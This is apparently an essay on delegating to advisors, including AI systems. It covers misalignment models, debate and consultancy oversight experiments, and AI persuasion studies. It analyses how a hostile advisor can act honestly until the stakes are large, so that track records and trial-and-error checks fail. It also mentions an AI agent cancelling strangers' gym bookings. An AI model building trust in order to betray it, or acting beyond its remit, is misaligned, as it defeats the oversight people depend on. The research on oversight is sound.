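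The agent is still a much better forecaster than she is. She expects his average squared error, or Brier score, to be 0.165 and her own to be 0.24. If the ticket price were equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, she would gain $3.75 on average by letting him decide whether to buy. Letting him decide would hurt her only at prices between $80 and $90. A good score therefore justifies delegating a typical mixture of decisions, but she needs total trust before delegating all of them, including those that hit the advisor's weak spot.

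Dorst and colleagues showed that a person totally trusts an advisor if and only if she expects it to be at least as accurate as herself on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if someone who wants a good score does best by stating her real opinion, as with the Brier score. Molinari (2023) gave a more direct proof in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* by measuring inaccuracy through gambles. An inaccurate person accepts some gambles that lose and refuses some that would have won, and her inaccuracy is the total of those losses and missed gains. Weighting the gambles differently produces a different measure, so being more accurate on every measure amounts to making better decisions on average for every weighting of the gambles she might face.

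A person can trust an advisor's probabilities and still have reason not to let it decide. Dorst and colleagues give a case where, if she learned that the advisor thought something at least 70% likely, for example, she would always think it at least 70% likely too. A project gains 29 in one situation, loses 3 in a second and loses 13 in a third, and she puts their chances at 17%, 56% and 27%. She can't tell which of three sets of beliefs the advisor holds, but it would accept the project under all of them, so she expects to lose 0.26 by delegating. Total trust rules this out because it covers the advisor's estimate of the project's payoff as well as the chance of each situation.

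A stricter condition would require a person to adopt the expert's exact opinions after learning them. Dorst and colleagues reject it because experts may doubt their own expertise. Suppose a mechanic thinks there is an 80% chance that she is the best-informed person in the garage. Someone who assumes she is the best-informed person is certain of it, so he can't also adopt her 80% estimate. Total trust still allows him to defer to her.

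Earlier philosophers had repaired the strict condition by having people adopt the opinions the expert would hold if she learned that she was the expert. But a person can meet the repaired condition even when the advisor is reliably wrong. Suppose a car has a fault in either the engine or the gearbox, and a mechanic always ends up 80% confident of the wrong one. The owner, who has no idea which is faulty, gains 1 for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one. He meets the repaired condition, but he can expect −1 if he lets her decide and 0 if he guesses for himself.

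When there are two options, a sincere advisor who is always wrong is very useful to consult, because the person she advises can do the opposite of what she recommends and be right every time. If he let her decide, he would get the wrong option every time. Unlike a hostile advisor, she isn't trying to mislead him, so she won't change her reports when she notices what he is doing.

### When the goals may differ as well

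The seller could be sure that the agent shared her goals. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. The paper is mainly about when people should delegate to AI systems, whose goals and beliefs are both uncertain, but its mathematics applies to any advisor that maximises its own expected payoff.

Herrmann and colleagues asked again when it would be rational to delegate every possible decision. Suppose the person learned exactly what the advisor believed and wanted. If this would lead her to prefer option A to option B, the theorem requires that the advisor also prefer A to B. This must hold for every pair of options and every combination of beliefs and goals the advisor might have. They describe this as near-perfect alignment.

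The proof turns any disagreement into a decision that she should not have delegated. Imagine that, in some circumstances, the advisor would prefer B while she, knowing its beliefs and goals, would prefer A. Now offer a choice between two options that differ only in those circumstances, where one gives A and the other B. Everywhere else they are identical. The advisor takes the option with B, and she would have done better to choose for herself. (The proof assumes that the advisor knows its own beliefs and goals, and that options can be combined in this way.)

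Even the saver's advisor with a bias of 0.01 fails this standard, because if the choice were between her best fraction and a very slightly higher one, the advisor would pick the higher one. Yet in the standard model, she gains by delegating the decision to an advisor with a bias of up to 0.289. The theorem is strict because "every decision" includes ones designed to expose a disagreement. It is therefore a poor reason to refuse all delegation, though it is a good reason not to sign an unlimited power of attorney.

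Herrmann and colleagues make the same point with a bet on rain. A person can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, but she doesn't yet know its price. She thinks rain is 50% likely. The advisor shares her goals and will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She thinks its forecasts are so timid that rain is certain if it says 60% and impossible if it says 40%.

If the ticket costs 50 cents, the advisor will buy it only when it thinks rain is 60% likely. She believes it will be right every time, so she expects 25 cents from delegating and nothing from deciding alone. At 30 cents both would buy whatever the advisor's estimate, and at 90 cents neither would. She therefore never expects to lose by delegating this bet, whatever the price. They still disagree, because if she learned that its estimate was 60%, she would pay 90 cents and the advisor would refuse. They don't need to agree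 completely as long as she delegates only bets on rain.

### A box and an advisor with a hidden preference

A person usually has to decide whether to delegate before she knows which decisions will come up. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she compare how well she and the advisor would do on average over the decisions she expects to face, weighting each by its likelihood. An advisor that gets some of them wrong is acceptable if it does better overall than she would.

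They illustrate this with a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Whoever decides can open the box or leave it shut. The person gets what is inside if it is opened and nothing if it stays shut. If she decides alone, she opens it, because the three values average 2.00.

The advisor knows more than she does because, before deciding, it looks into a different box and learns one value that isn't in this one. But it also has a preference of its own, which she doesn't know. It is equally likely to be eager, in which case opening the box is worth 4 more to it than to her, or reluctant, in which case opening is worth 3 less.

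| Value the advisor rules out | Average of the other two | Best choice for the person | Eager advisor | Reluctant advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Open | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | Open | Opens | Leaves it shut |
| 8 | −1 | Leave it shut | Opens | Leaves it shut |
| Person's average payoff | | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

The eager advisor opens the box every time, just as she would have done with no advisor, so its knowledge does her no good. The reluctant one opens it only when the loss is impossible, and so misses some good boxes. Since she is equally likely to have either, she can expect 1.92 from delegating, slightly less than the 2.00 from deciding alone. Herrmann and colleagues also conclude that she should not delegate. (The totals they print don't match their own table of outcomes, because they leave out one gain of 3 and one of 8. This makes delegation look much worse than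 it is, but the verdict stands.)

Asking for a plain yes or no doesn't help her either. If the advisor recommends what it would do itself, a "no" can only come from a reluctant advisor that has ruled out either 3 or 8, and she can't tell which. Opening the box is worth 1.5 on average in the first case and −1 in the second, or 0.25 overall, so she opens it anyway, as she does after a "yes". The recommendation never changes her choice, and she ends up with 2.00. Finding out whether the advisor is eager or reluctant would make no difference, because a "yes" from an eager advisor gives her no information and she already knows that every "no" comes from a reluctant one.

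If the advisor reported which value it had ruled out, she could make the best choice in every row and expect 2.33. This is the most its knowledge could be worth to her, and she can expect it whatever the advisor wants, as long as the report is true. But an eager advisor that had ruled out 8 would be tempted to say −5, and a reluctant one that had ruled out 3 would be tempted to say 8. She can expect the full 2.33 if the advisor has to open the other box in front of her.

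She could tolerate some disagreement in this example. An advisor whose preference for opening was anywhere between −1.5 and +1 would make the best choice in every row, so its different goals would not harm her. Suppose she thinks the advisor may be harmless in this way, and that otherwise it is eager or reluctant as before. Compared with deciding alone, she gains 1/3 by delegating to a harmless advisor and loses 1/12 by delegating to one of the others. The formula from the doors example then gives a threshold of 1/5. If the chance that the advisor is harmless is higher than that, she should let it decide, even if it is more likely than not to have a preference that distorts its choices.

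In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, a different advisor charges $50. The box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and the advisor again rules out one value, but it weighs each sum by its square root, so it gives the large loss too little weight. They conclude that the person should delegate despite the fee, which is wrong in expected money. If she decides alone, she leaves the box shut and gets nothing. The advisor's choices would earn her about $23 on average before the fee, so she would lose about $27 by hiring it. Even if she owed the fee only when the advisor opened the box, which it does half the time, she would lose about $2 on average.

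### An advisor with more options

All of these advisors could do only what the person could have done herself. A more capable advisor can often do things she can't, which can also change the decisions that come up. An AI system, for example, may get into fast automated negotiations that no human would have entered. Herrmann and colleagues point out that she must then compare how well she would do on the decisions she would face with how well the advisor would do on the different decisions it would face.

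Giving both sides the same beliefs and goals isolates the effect of reach. The person faces one of three boxes at random. She knows which values each box might contain, and can open the one she faces or leave it shut. The advisor faces one of those three boxes or one of two others.

| Possible values | Average | Choice | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Open | Both |
| −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Open (makes no difference) | Both |
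| −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave shut | Both |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Open | Advisor only |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Open | Advisor only |

On average, the person earns 0.67 by deciding alone and 1.90 if the advisor acts for her. The advisor is no wiser than she is, and she earns more only because it can reach better boxes. She could pay it any fixed fee less than 1.23 and still earn more than she would alone. Herrmann and colleagues add that reach can in principle make up for any difference in goals. If the advisor's worst option for her is better than the best she can get by herself, she should delegate even to an advisor that tries to harm her.

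I doubt this extreme case comes up often, because an advisor that can do more good than she can is usually able to do more harm too. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that reach can make things much worse. To see by how much, suppose the advisor sometimes gets a sixth box, from which the person always loses 12, and compare three possible advisors. One shares her goals. Another opens every box, perhaps because somebody pays it for each one. The third is hostile and opens a box only when she can expect to lose from it.

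| Advisor | Her average payoff with five boxes | Her average payoff with the sixth added |
|---|---|---|
| Shares her goals | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| Opens every box | 1.57 | −0.69 |
| Hostile | −0.33 | −2.28 |

With five boxes, she should delegate even if she is certain that the advisor opens everything, because delegating earns her 1.57, compared with 0.67 alone. With the sixth box, she should delegate only if there is at least a 60% chance that the advisor shares her goals and doesn't open everything. If the sixth box lost her 120 instead of 12, the chance would have to be about 95%. For an advisor that might be hostile, adding the sixth box with a loss of 12 raises the required chance that it shares her goals from 45% to 76%.

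An advisor's greater knowledge is therefore a reason to let it decide, but its greater reach can be a reason not to. With more doors, she knows less compared with the advisor, so she can let it decide while being less sure that it is friendly. Greater reach can increase what she gains from a friendly advisor, but it can also increase what she loses to an unfriendly one, possibly without limit. Herrmann and colleagues sketch a method for low-stakes, repeatable decisions, which is to learn by trial and error which advisors do better. That method doesn't help if she can't risk the sixth box being opened even once.

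She also has to know that the sixth box exists. Andrew Bird, for example, didn't know that his AI agent could cancel strangers' gym bookings. Someone who can't tell what an advisor's goals are may still be able to find out what it can do and remove some of those options. In the six-box example, locking the last box would make it worth delegating to the advisor that opens everything, even if she learned nothing more about its goals.

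## Checking advice you could not have produced yourself

Locking the sixth box protects the person only against an option she knows about. To guard against options she doesn't know about, she can ask for a recommendation, examine it, and then decide for herself. She usually asks because she can't find the answer herself, so she can't check the advice by working out the answer. But unlike someone facing a row of closed doors, she can often judge a plan she couldn't have made. A walker who couldn't have planned a route across a mountain range can still notice that it crosses a river where there is no bridge.

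### What keeping the choice is worth

Adding her own judgement to the earlier comparison of friendly and hostile advisors shows how good it has to be. As before, the advisor is friendly with probability *p*, and following it gains her *G* if it is friendly and costs her *H* if it is hostile. If she delegates, she can expect

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*H*.

If she keeps the choice, she accepts good advice with probability *r* and catches bad advice with probability *d*. When she rejects advice, she does what she would have done without it, which counts as zero. She can then expect

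*prG* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*H*.

Suppose the advisor is 90% likely to be friendly, good advice gains her 10 and bad advice costs her 100.

| What she does | Good advice accepted (*r*) | Bad advice caught (*d*) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advisor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Delegates | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Checks with some skill | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Accepts 60% of everything | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
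| Rejects some good advice and no bad advice | 0.6 | 0 | −4.6 |

A person who checks advice with some skill, instead of delegating, avoids an expected harm of 5 by rejecting bad advice but loses an expected gain of 3.6 by rejecting good advice. If the harm from bad advice were only 10, she would avoid an expected harm of just 0.5 and still lose the 3.6. Delegating would then have an expected value of 8, and checking 4.9. Checking is worthwhile mainly when the harm bad advice can do is much larger than the gain from good advice.

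She also has to do better than she would by ignoring the advisor, which requires

*r*/(1 − *d*) > (1 − *p*)*H*/(*pG*).

The left side is how many times likelier she is to accept a good piece of advice than a bad one. In this example it has to exceed 1.11. If the loss from bad advice were 1,000, it would have to exceed 11.1, so someone who accepts 60% of good advice could accept only about 5% of bad advice. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad has a ratio of exactly 1, and keeping the choice gets her only a fraction of what delegating would have.

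The last row of the table, where she is worse off than if she had delegated, is plausible because a hostile advisor will try to make its advice look sensible, and a friendly advisor's best ideas may look strange to someone who knows less. In the model, *d* reflects only the checks she makes, so even an expert has a *d* of zero if she approves recommendations without reading them.

### Chess players who can't trust their advisors

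Chess is convenient for studying this because computers play it far better than people and every game has a clear result. Miller and colleagues proposed training an AI advisee, its AI opponent, and two AI advisors, one friendly and one hostile. The experimenters would assign the advisee one of the two advisors at random and tell it the odds, but not which advisor it had. The odds would be poor enough that always following the advice was worse than always ignoring it. To test whether the advice affected the advisee's choice, the experimenters could have it pick a move before receiving the advice, then let it keep that move or switch to one the advisor suggested.

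A hostile advisor in this game has to suggest moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later, because the advisee would stop listening after obvious blunders. Which moves look good to a human advisee depends on psychology as well as on the rules of chess. The advisor can also suggest strong moves to gain trust, but too many may put the advisee in a position it can win without help.

The friendly advisor has a similar problem. Perfect play in some endgames looks bizarre to people, so Miller and colleagues suggest that the advisor may need moves that both are strong and look strong. If it chooses a slightly weaker move that the player will recognise as good, it gives up some of *G* to raise *r*.

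A group of amateurs tried a version of this with human advisors. *Deception Chess* (2023), a write-up by an organiser called Zane, describes the first game. Alex, who was very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's rating scale, played a computer that Zane put at 1200 to 1300. Without help, Alex could have expected to score about 9%. His three advisors were about 1500 to 1600, so each could have expected to score about 98% against him. One of them, Zane, was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make Alex lose.

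Alex won, but at the end he was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest advisor. That liar had planned to give good advice until Alex trusted him and then betray him, but the computer played so badly that the game ended first. At move 21, the liar steered Alex away from a move that Zane supported by inventing a danger that Alex's queen might get trapped. The danger turned out to be real, so the lie saved Alex from a serious mistake. Later, Zane proposed giving up a pawn to reach a simpler, winning position. Everyone was suspicious of the sacrifice, and Alex rejected it.

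Alex said he had tried to judge the moves, not the advisors. He asked whether each suggestion would leave him better off than the alternatives, and avoided positions that looked risky. He also treated agreement among all three advisors as strong evidence for a move, which was sensible because one of them was honest.

In the second game, the player was a beginner and his advisors were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. He was unsure of chess notation and worried throughout about running out of time. When he had little time left, one of the liars told him to take a rook with his knight. The honest advisor insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but the player took the rook immediately, lost his queen on the next move and was soon checkmated. Afterwards he said he was sure that the advisor who suggested the capture had been lying. When he learned of a second liar, he identified that one too,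 with 90% confidence.

The winner misidentified the honest advisor, while the loser identified both liars. Two games are too few to show how often either happens, and in the first one the opponent's mistakes mattered at least as much as the advice. But the games illustrate that judging a recommendation and judging the person who makes it are different skills. The second game also shows how a larger gap in skill could make checking harder. The advisors could not discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued from general principles, and the honest advisor found it harder than the liars did to justify his suggestions that way.

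### Good advice she can't follow up

Even a player who recognises the best move may not be able to use it. Suppose the move wins if he finds the right reply on each of the next ten turns, and he finds each one 90% of the time. His chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A simpler move that gives him a 60% chance of winning would be better advice for him, although a stronger player should choose the first move.

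If the advisor can help on all ten turns, the stronger move becomes the better recommendation again. But the player then has to accept ten moves he may not understand. Although he can still refuse any of them, stopping halfway could leave him worse off than if he had never started.

This also makes advisors harder to evaluate. A player who loses after the stronger move may blame the advice for mistakes he made in his own replies, and a hostile advisor can always claim the player failed to follow up properly. A patient who recovers badly from an operation faces the same difficulty if the surgeon blames her for skipping her exercises.

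### When a good record means little

Someone who can't judge the advice can look at how the advisor's earlier advice turned out. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied how a person whose motives are uncertain builds a reputation by reliably providing valuable information or services, and when that person gains by exploiting it.

As in the game with two prizes, a hostile advisor may help now in order to be trusted with more later. A case with two decisions shows how much larger the later stake must be for this to benefit the advisor. Each time, she chooses between two options without knowing which is right. She loses *x*₁ if she chooses wrongly the first time and *x*₂ if she chooses wrongly the second time, and a hostile advisor gains whatever she loses. She thinks the advisor is more likely friendly than not, so she starts by following its advice.

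If a hostile advisor lies the first time, it gains *x*₁ and she finds out what it is. She then ignores it and guesses, which goes wrong half the time, so it gains *x*₂/2 on average from the second decision. If it tells the truth first and lies afterwards, it gains nothing at first and *x*₂ later. It therefore stays honest the first time if

*x*₂ > *x*₁ + *x*₂/2,

or *x*₂ > 2*x*₁. When the second stake is more than twice the first, friendly and hostile advisors give the same honest advice to begin with, and she learns nothing about which one she has.

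A longer record of honest answers helps, but only if the next stake is not too large. Suppose there are nine decisions with a stake of 1, followed by one with a stake of *X*. A hostile advisor that lies immediately gains 1, then an average of 4 while the person it advises guesses on the next eight decisions, then an average of *X*/2 on the last. If it waits until the last decision to lie, it gains *X*. Waiting is better for the advisor if *X* is above 10. Nine honest answers would therefore be good evidence of friendliness before a decision with a stake of 5, but no evidence before one with a stake of 20.

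When the last stake is that large, she would be better off if a hostile advisor lied to her early. With stakes of 1 and 10, she loses 6 in total, on average, if the lie comes early and 10 if it comes late. *Good Lies* makes a related point about experts who care about their reputation. Truthful advice improves the current decision but can make it harder to learn about the expert's bias, so lying can be better overall if later decisions matter enough.

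Learning by trial and error fails against a hostile advisor that behaves honestly until the stakes are larger. In the method that Herrmann and colleagues sketch, the person repeatedly chooses whether to decide or delegate, and records the payoff. Under one standard rule, she picks the option with the higher score, which is its average payoff so far plus a bonus if she has rarely tried it. Preliminary simulations moved towards the best policy, as one would expect, because each option had a fixed average payoff. Delegating to a hostile advisor of this kind doesn't have one. After a hundred honest decisions worth 1 each, the rule would strongly favour delegating the next one, even if the advisor could now take 1,000.

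Some advisors would earn trust this way without planning to. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that people keep using an AI model in the same way as long as enough of its output meets their own standards of accuracy. Mistakes they can't recognise won't reduce their trust.

### Honest advisors who shade their advice

Closely tracking an advisor's record can also make an honest advisor less candid. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) studied an advisor who may share the decision-maker's aims or may always want the same decision regardless of the facts. In one of his examples, an investor is deciding how much to put into a risky asset, and the advisor may be trying to sell off surplus stock of it.

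Suppose the investor thinks there is an 80% chance that the advisor is unbiased. An unbiased advisor's information is right 90% of the time, and she reports it truthfully. A biased one always says "buy". The asset is equally likely to do well or badly. Once the investor sees which, he revises his opinion of the advisor.

| What the advisor said | How the asset did | Revised chance that she is unbiased |
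|---|---|---|
| "Buy" | Well | 78% |
| "Buy" | Badly | 29% |
| "Don't buy" | Well | 100% |
| "Don't buy" | Badly | 100% |

A biased advisor would never say "don't buy," so an unbiased advisor improves her reputation by saying it, even when she is wrong, and damages her reputation by saying "buy," even when she is right. She cares only about the quality of the investor's decisions, including future ones, but she still has a reason to say "don't buy" when she believes he should buy, because she wants him to listen to her next year.

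Morris uses the same squared loss as the saver's model. With the numbers above, an unbiased advisor would start to lie if the later decision mattered more than about 42 times as much as the current one. If the investor thought there was only a 50% chance that the advisor was unbiased, the threshold would fall to about 14 times. Suspicion therefore makes an unbiased advisor more tempted to lie. One later decision will rarely matter that much more than the current one, but someone who advises the same client for decades has many later decisions to consider.

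Morris proved that if the future matters enough, advice conveys no information, although an unbiased advisor wants exactly what the investor wants. Even unbiased advisors then say "don't buy" regardless of what they know, and the investor realises this.

Judging advisors by their advice still has benefits. Biased advisors give less biased advice when they have a reputation to protect, and the decision-maker learns something about who is biased. Morris found that whether these benefits outweigh the loss of candour depends on the circumstances. When they don't, the decision-maker would like to promise not to hold today's advice against the advisor, but that promise is hard to keep.

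### Evidence she can check

Reputation matters less if the advisor can support its advice with evidence she can verify. In the first model, such evidence raises *d* because a hostile advisor can't produce valid evidence for a false claim. It also raises *r* because she can accept a friendly advisor's advice even when it seems implausible to her.

You may not have to check all of an advisor's work. Suppose the advisor presents a calculation with 1,000 steps, each simple enough for you to verify. If a second advisor claims that step 612 is wrong, you can settle the dispute by checking that step. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes formal protocols that work on a similar principle. An efficient algorithm does most of the checking and needs only a few human judgements to catch a wrong claim.

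But many arguments don't break down into steps like these. The case for a merger or for surgery depends on many judgements, each a little uncertain, and a critic may be sure the conclusion is wrong but unable to point to one false step. Researchers on AI oversight call some of these "obfuscated arguments", which persuade the judge but are hard for her to evaluate.

### Advisors who want opposite things

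To be a useful check on the first advisor, a second advisor has to want to find the first one's mistakes. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who consults two experts one after the other. As in Crawford and Sobel, the experts offer no proof of what they say. The decision-maker always gains by consulting both if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

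Suppose a saver has two advisors, one that earns more when she buys shares and one that earns more when she buys bonds. If both recommend shares, the second is advising against its own interest, which makes the recommendation much easier to believe. If both earn more when she buys shares, she would have expected the second to recommend them anyway.

Krishna and Morgan found that even opposed experts don't reveal everything if each speaks only once. If they can rebut each other in a longer debate, the decision-maker may learn the whole truth.

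Opposed advisors may also do less research. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* considers experts who invest in gathering evidence and can hide whatever doesn't suit them. Each has less reason to investigate when another is doing so, because the other's findings partly make up for favourable evidence he didn't look for. The decision-maker may therefore prefer one biased expert to several, even when she could also hear from someone with the opposite bias. A second opinion from the other side is likely to help when the experts already know the facts, but one well-motivated expert may discover more when the facts still have to be found.

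### One AI advisor or a debate between two

AI researchers have tested something similar. In a "debate", two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which answer is right. The usual comparison is "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. Experimenters tell the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time they assign the wrong one.

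In experiments by Michael, Khan, Kenton and their respective colleagues in 2023 and 2024, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many human judges went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges in one of the 2024 experiments agreed more often with more capable consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

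Those results have two limitations. Debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, so some of the benefit may have come from quoting useful passages. Debate was also compared with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which is a weak baseline because a real advisor would normally recommend the answer it prefers. Later researchers addressed both problems.

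*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with strong existing beliefs judge claims about COVID-19. With debate, they reached 70.1% accuracy. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%, which may suggest that AI models could take over the judging.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They collected 507 judgements from people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. About half of the participants began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. The advisors were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each debater had three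 turns of up to 100 words.

| What human judges had | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI advisor | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a confidence-weighted group vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements after a debate were statistically significant. But random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so more than half of the individual judges' improvement only brought them up to chance. The debate group also started ten percentage points below the group with a single advisor, which left it more room to improve. The result supports debate over a single persuasive advisor, but a person who is right 58% of the time can't safely rely on her own verdict when a mistake would cause great harm.

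Verdicts given with high confidence were more often correct. Across the judges who saw a debate, including those who then discussed it in groups, accuracy was 61.3%. Among verdicts with at least 85% confidence it was 75%, though only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident. A person could therefore act on advice only when the debate leaves her very confident, and otherwise do what she would have done alone. She would turn down more good advice but also accept less bad advice.

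Results for AI judges varied. With no beliefs imposed on them, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than the human judges.

Letting judges talk to each other did not reliably help. Human judges were no more accurate after discussing the debate than before. In panels of three copies of one AI model, 25% of minority judges changed their answers during discussion, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree on an answer, 54% of minority judges changed theirs, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When Carro and colleagues used seven different judges drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

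*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed the requirement to defend an assigned answer. One model proposed its own solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic then said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge heard only the proposer defending its solution. Both kinds of problem had right answers that the researchers could check.

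The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested, adding 7 to 16 points to the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. In one of those pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro was both proposer and critic and could solve 62.5% of the puzzles by itself. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5%, so it was mostly checking answers it could not have produced.

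In those three pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct ones about as often as before. In terms of the first model, *d* rose while *r* stayed about the same. For the person whose advisor was 90% likely to be friendly, raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase her expected result from 0.4 to 1.4.

The other two pairs gained nothing. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling whether a solution was right, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it judges solutions better than the person or model it assists, and if its claims get checked. Useful critics supplied something specific, such as an input that would make the program fail. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable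 difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and it's unclear whether the same would hold for a business plan, where the judge can't run a test.

### When the advisor is more persuasive than any person

Hearing an advisor out is risky because she may accept more of what it says, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose persuasion raises *r* to 0.9 but lowers *d* to 0.1. With the earlier numbers, her expected result is −0.9, almost the same as if she had delegated. She still makes the choice, but examining the advice no longer protects her from accepting bad advice.

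*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 listeners, in which AI systems and people tried to change opinions on British policy questions or raise money for charity. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could earn cash prizes. The debaters moved listeners' opinions 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters.

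The advantage extended to donations. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional canvasser. The AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Volume seems to explain much of the difference. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half to reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true.

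Listeners were almost unable to tell when the claims were false. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's feeling that the other side had lied. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. These listeners had come to discuss a policy rather than check facts, so someone trying to catch errors may do better. They were also discussing political opinions, where there is often no right answer that a listener could be persuaded to give up.

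Limiting the speed and length of the advice is therefore a promising precaution, and is easy to enforce when the advisor is software. It also gives a person time to check each claim. But a friendly advisor may need space to explain an unfamiliar idea, so a strict limit could also make the person reject more good advice.

Waiting may also help, if the decision allows it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of the AI conversations on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Most people can't wait nearly that long to decide, and nobody measured how much of the effect had worn off after a week.

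## Weighing the advisor's judgement or letting it replace your own

Suppose a doctor recommends an operation, and the patient has heard him out, read what she can and still thinks she would be better off without it. She could treat his opinion as strong evidence, weigh it with her own reasons and choose the option with more support. Or she could let his judgement replace her own, which philosophers call preemption, and have the operation. She has the right to refuse either way, so the two approaches differ on how she should use that right.

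### Raz's account of authority

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's own will to someone else's. He answers that authority should serve the people under it, a view he first set out at length in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

Raz's "normal justification thesis" gives the usual test of authority. Someone has authority over a person if following his directives is likely to help her act on the reasons that already apply to her better than trying to act on them directly would. For a patient who wants to walk without pain, the test is whether following her doctor makes that more likely. He can therefore have authority over her choice of medicines and none over her savings. Raz also holds that an authority should base its directives on those same reasons. A surgeon who recommends operations to fill his schedule fails to do this.

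According to the preemption thesis, a directive replaces the recipient's own reasons for and against the action rather than being added to them as one more consideration.

Raz would let an advisor's judgement replace your own only in matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for yourself. *The Service Conception* calls this the independence condition. Choosing a husband may not meet it, even if a matchmaker would choose better.

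Raz's account also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate and so deserves to be followed. Placani criticises the account for this requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The saver faces the same difficulty in forming reliable beliefs when she tries to estimate her advisor's knowledge and bias.

### Why her own judgement can make her worse off

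Raz's main argument for preemption is about error rates. Suppose the patient faces 100 yes-or-no questions about her treatment. The doctor is right 90% of the time, the patient is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patient right | 54 | 6 |
| Patient wrong | 36 | 4 |

They disagree on 42 questions, and the doctor is right on 36 of those, or 86%. Suppose she gives his opinion extra weight but still keeps her own answer in 30% of their disagreements, and is no more likely to keep it when she is right. On average, she corrects 1.8 of his mistakes and rejects 10.8 of his correct answers. Her accuracy is 81%, but it would be 90% if she always followed him.

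This result holds whether or not their errors are independent. If she overrode him in every disagreement, she would be following her own judgement and be right 60% of the time. Overriding him in a random 30% of disagreements takes her 30% of the way from 90% down to 60%. Raz concludes that she can match the authority's accuracy only by letting his judgement preempt hers altogether.

Weighing can also go wrong because the person weighs with the same faculties that made her judgement unreliable. Lackey (2018) rejects preemption in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* but gives a good example of its appeal. Someone knows she is bad at recognising sexist remarks and that her colleague is good at it. If she weighs her colleague's verdict against her own impressions, her blind spot can affect both the impressions and the weighing.

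### From what to do to what to believe

A patient can have the operation while privately thinking the doctor is wrong. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, extends Raz's account to beliefs and argues that the patient should often believe the doctor as well. If the patient conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the doctor believes than by working it out herself, his belief should replace her other reasons on the question. Zagzebski's second test is whether a belief taken from the doctor is more likely to survive the patient's own careful reflection than one she forms alone. Few people average a thermometer's reading with their own guess at the temperature, and Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, according to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority*.

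Zagzebski also appeals to experiments in which people and rats predicted whether a red or a green light would flash. If green flashes 75% of the time, a rat that always picks green is right 75% of the time. People tend to pick green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). She thinks someone who follows an expert only most of the time makes the same mistake.

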